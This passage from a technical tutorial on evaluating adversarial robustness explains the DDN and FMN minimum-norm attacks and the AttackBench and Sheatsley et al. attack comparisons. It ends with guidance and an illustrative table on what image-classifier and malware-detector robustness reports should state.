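Minimum-distance attacks make the third check easier, because a single run covers every ε. At each step, DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm), an L2 attack by Rony and colleagues, follows the gradient and rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the model misclassifies the result, DDN lowers ε for the next step. Otherwise, it raises ε.

Pintor and three co-authors extended the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞ in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Their attack, FMN, uses the lead m of the correct class's score over the next highest. The lead is negative once the model is wrong. FMN sets ε by one of three rules:

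- **No adversarial example found yet:** ε becomes the current size of the perturbation plus m/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of m and ‖g‖ is its dual norm.
- **The current input fools the model:** ε falls by a fraction γ, and never exceeds the smallest successful size so far.
- **An earlier input fooled the model but the current one doesn't:** ε rises by the fraction γ.

The first rule estimates the distance to the boundary from the first-order argument for a single step. With the gradient (4, −3, 1, 0.5), the dual norm for an L∞ budget is 8.5, so a lead of 0.34 gives an estimated distance of 0.34/8.5 = 0.04. If the attack succeeds at a budget of 0.05 and γ is 0.1, the next budget is 0.045 and, if that works, 0.0405. If 0.0405 fails, the budget rises to about 0.0446. FMN shrinks γ during the run, so these changes around the boundary get smaller.

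Under every metric, including L∞, FMN divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, moves the perturbation along the result by a step size that shrinks over time, and projects it into the current budget. The metric affects the budget and the projection but not the direction of the step. Unlike DDN, FMN doesn't stretch a perturbation that is shorter than ε. "Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints" reports that constant rescaling hinders the search under other norms, especially sparse ones.

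### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare such attacks fairly. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The researchers searched for the smallest ε at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded on each image, so they could plot curves for these attacks too.

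The benchmark scores each attack against the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Suppose the best distances for five images are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09. The area under the accuracy curve is their average, 0.034. An attack that never worked would leave accuracy at 80% up to 0.09, for an area of 0.072. If another attack finds distances of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, its area is 0.040 and its score is (0.072 − 0.040)/(0.072 − 0.034), or 84%.

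On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ-zero ranked first under L0, DDN under L2, and a targeted version of Auto-PGD under L∞. Under L1, PDPGD, another minimum-distance attack, ranked first on CIFAR-10, and Auto-PGD ranked first on ImageNet. Members of the AttackBench team had designed σ-zero and DDN, so independent replication would be useful, though the benchmark's code is public.

None of the winners used a fixed step size, which Cinà and colleagues take to confirm that shrinking the step helps. This is weak evidence because the attacks also differ in other ways. Under L∞, the iterative sign method scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet, compared with 97.6% and 99.2% for the winner. A single sign step scored only 62.9% on CIFAR-10, so taking repeated steps seems to matter much more than varying their size.

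The choice of software can matter more than either. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% under L1 on CIFAR-10 in its original code but about 26% in the ART library. The ART version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while another library's version scored 97% with the loss based on ratios of score differences. The loss may not fully explain this gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

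No attack scored 100%, so combining several gives a stronger test. AttackBench covers only image classifiers, and its rankings may not hold elsewhere. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on a wider range of data. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts: the loss, the way of ranking features, the norm of the step, the optimiser, the random start and the treatment of the box constraint. They recombined these parts into 576 attacks and ran them on three image datasets, two of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware.

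No attack was best at every budget. Under L0, the attacks' rankings were fairly similar across datasets, except CIFAR-10. Under L∞, rankings were almost identical between the two network-traffic datasets and between digits and pictures of clothing, but less similar between different kinds of data. Adversarial training could also change the rankings substantially. Under L2 on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one.

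Sheatsley and colleagues also compared step types directly and found that, under L2 budgets, sign steps beat steps along the gradient in 21 of 42 comparisons. Some of the budgets also counted computing time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that the best single step makes the best iterative attack.

The effect of other choices also depended on the setting. Random starts helped in 61% of the comparisons, but under L0 they changed many features at once, which used up most of the budget. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat the ratio loss in 96% of comparisons, whereas Croce and Hein had found the ratio loss much stronger with Auto-PGD, so it is safest to run the attack with both losses. The malware and network results apply only to feature vectors, because the attacks didn't have to produce working programs or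 valid traffic.

### What a report should state

A report should let readers repeat the test and see the result of each check. The table sketches two such reports, in which all the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Image classifier | Binary-feature malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 malicious apps, 10,000 features |
| Performance without attack | 88.0% accuracy | 95.0% of malware caught, 1.0% of benign apps flagged |
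| Attacker's access | Full access to weights | Full access to weights |
| Metric and budget | L∞, ε = 8/255 on a 0–1 scale | L0, at most 20 features |
| Allowed changes | Any colour value, within 0–1 | Additions only, from a published list of 4,000 features |
| Main attack | PGD, 40 steps of 2/255, five random starts | Adds the absent feature with the most helpful gradient, then recomputes |
| Losses | Cross-entropy and score difference | Score difference |
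| Software | Library, version and changed settings | Own code, published |
| Result at the budget | At most 52.1% robust accuracy | At most 61.0% of malware caught |
| Curve | 80% at 2/255, 69% at 4/255, 21% at 16/255 | 84% after 5 additions, 73% after 10 |
| Use of budget | All failed attempts reached 8/255 | All failed attempts used 20 additions |
| Loss against steps | Rose until step 25, then levelled off | Rose with nearly every addition |
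| Very large budget | 0% accuracy at ε = 1 | 2% caught with unlimited additions |
| Other settings | Steps of 1/255 and 4/255 within 0.4 points | Adding two features at a time was weaker |
| Final input | Saved as 8-bit files, then tested again | Every value 0 or 1, no original feature removed |
| Gradient-free attack | Random search broke no further images | Copying features from benign apps evaded detection with no further apps |
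| Not tested | Rotation, cropping, other metrics | Whether the altered apps would run |

The report also has to give the denominator of each percentage. In the malware column, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 apps before the attack and 610 after it, so the attack's success rate is 34% of all the apps but 36% of those the detector had caught. Papers use both conventions, and the two rates differ more when the detector misses many apps before the attack.
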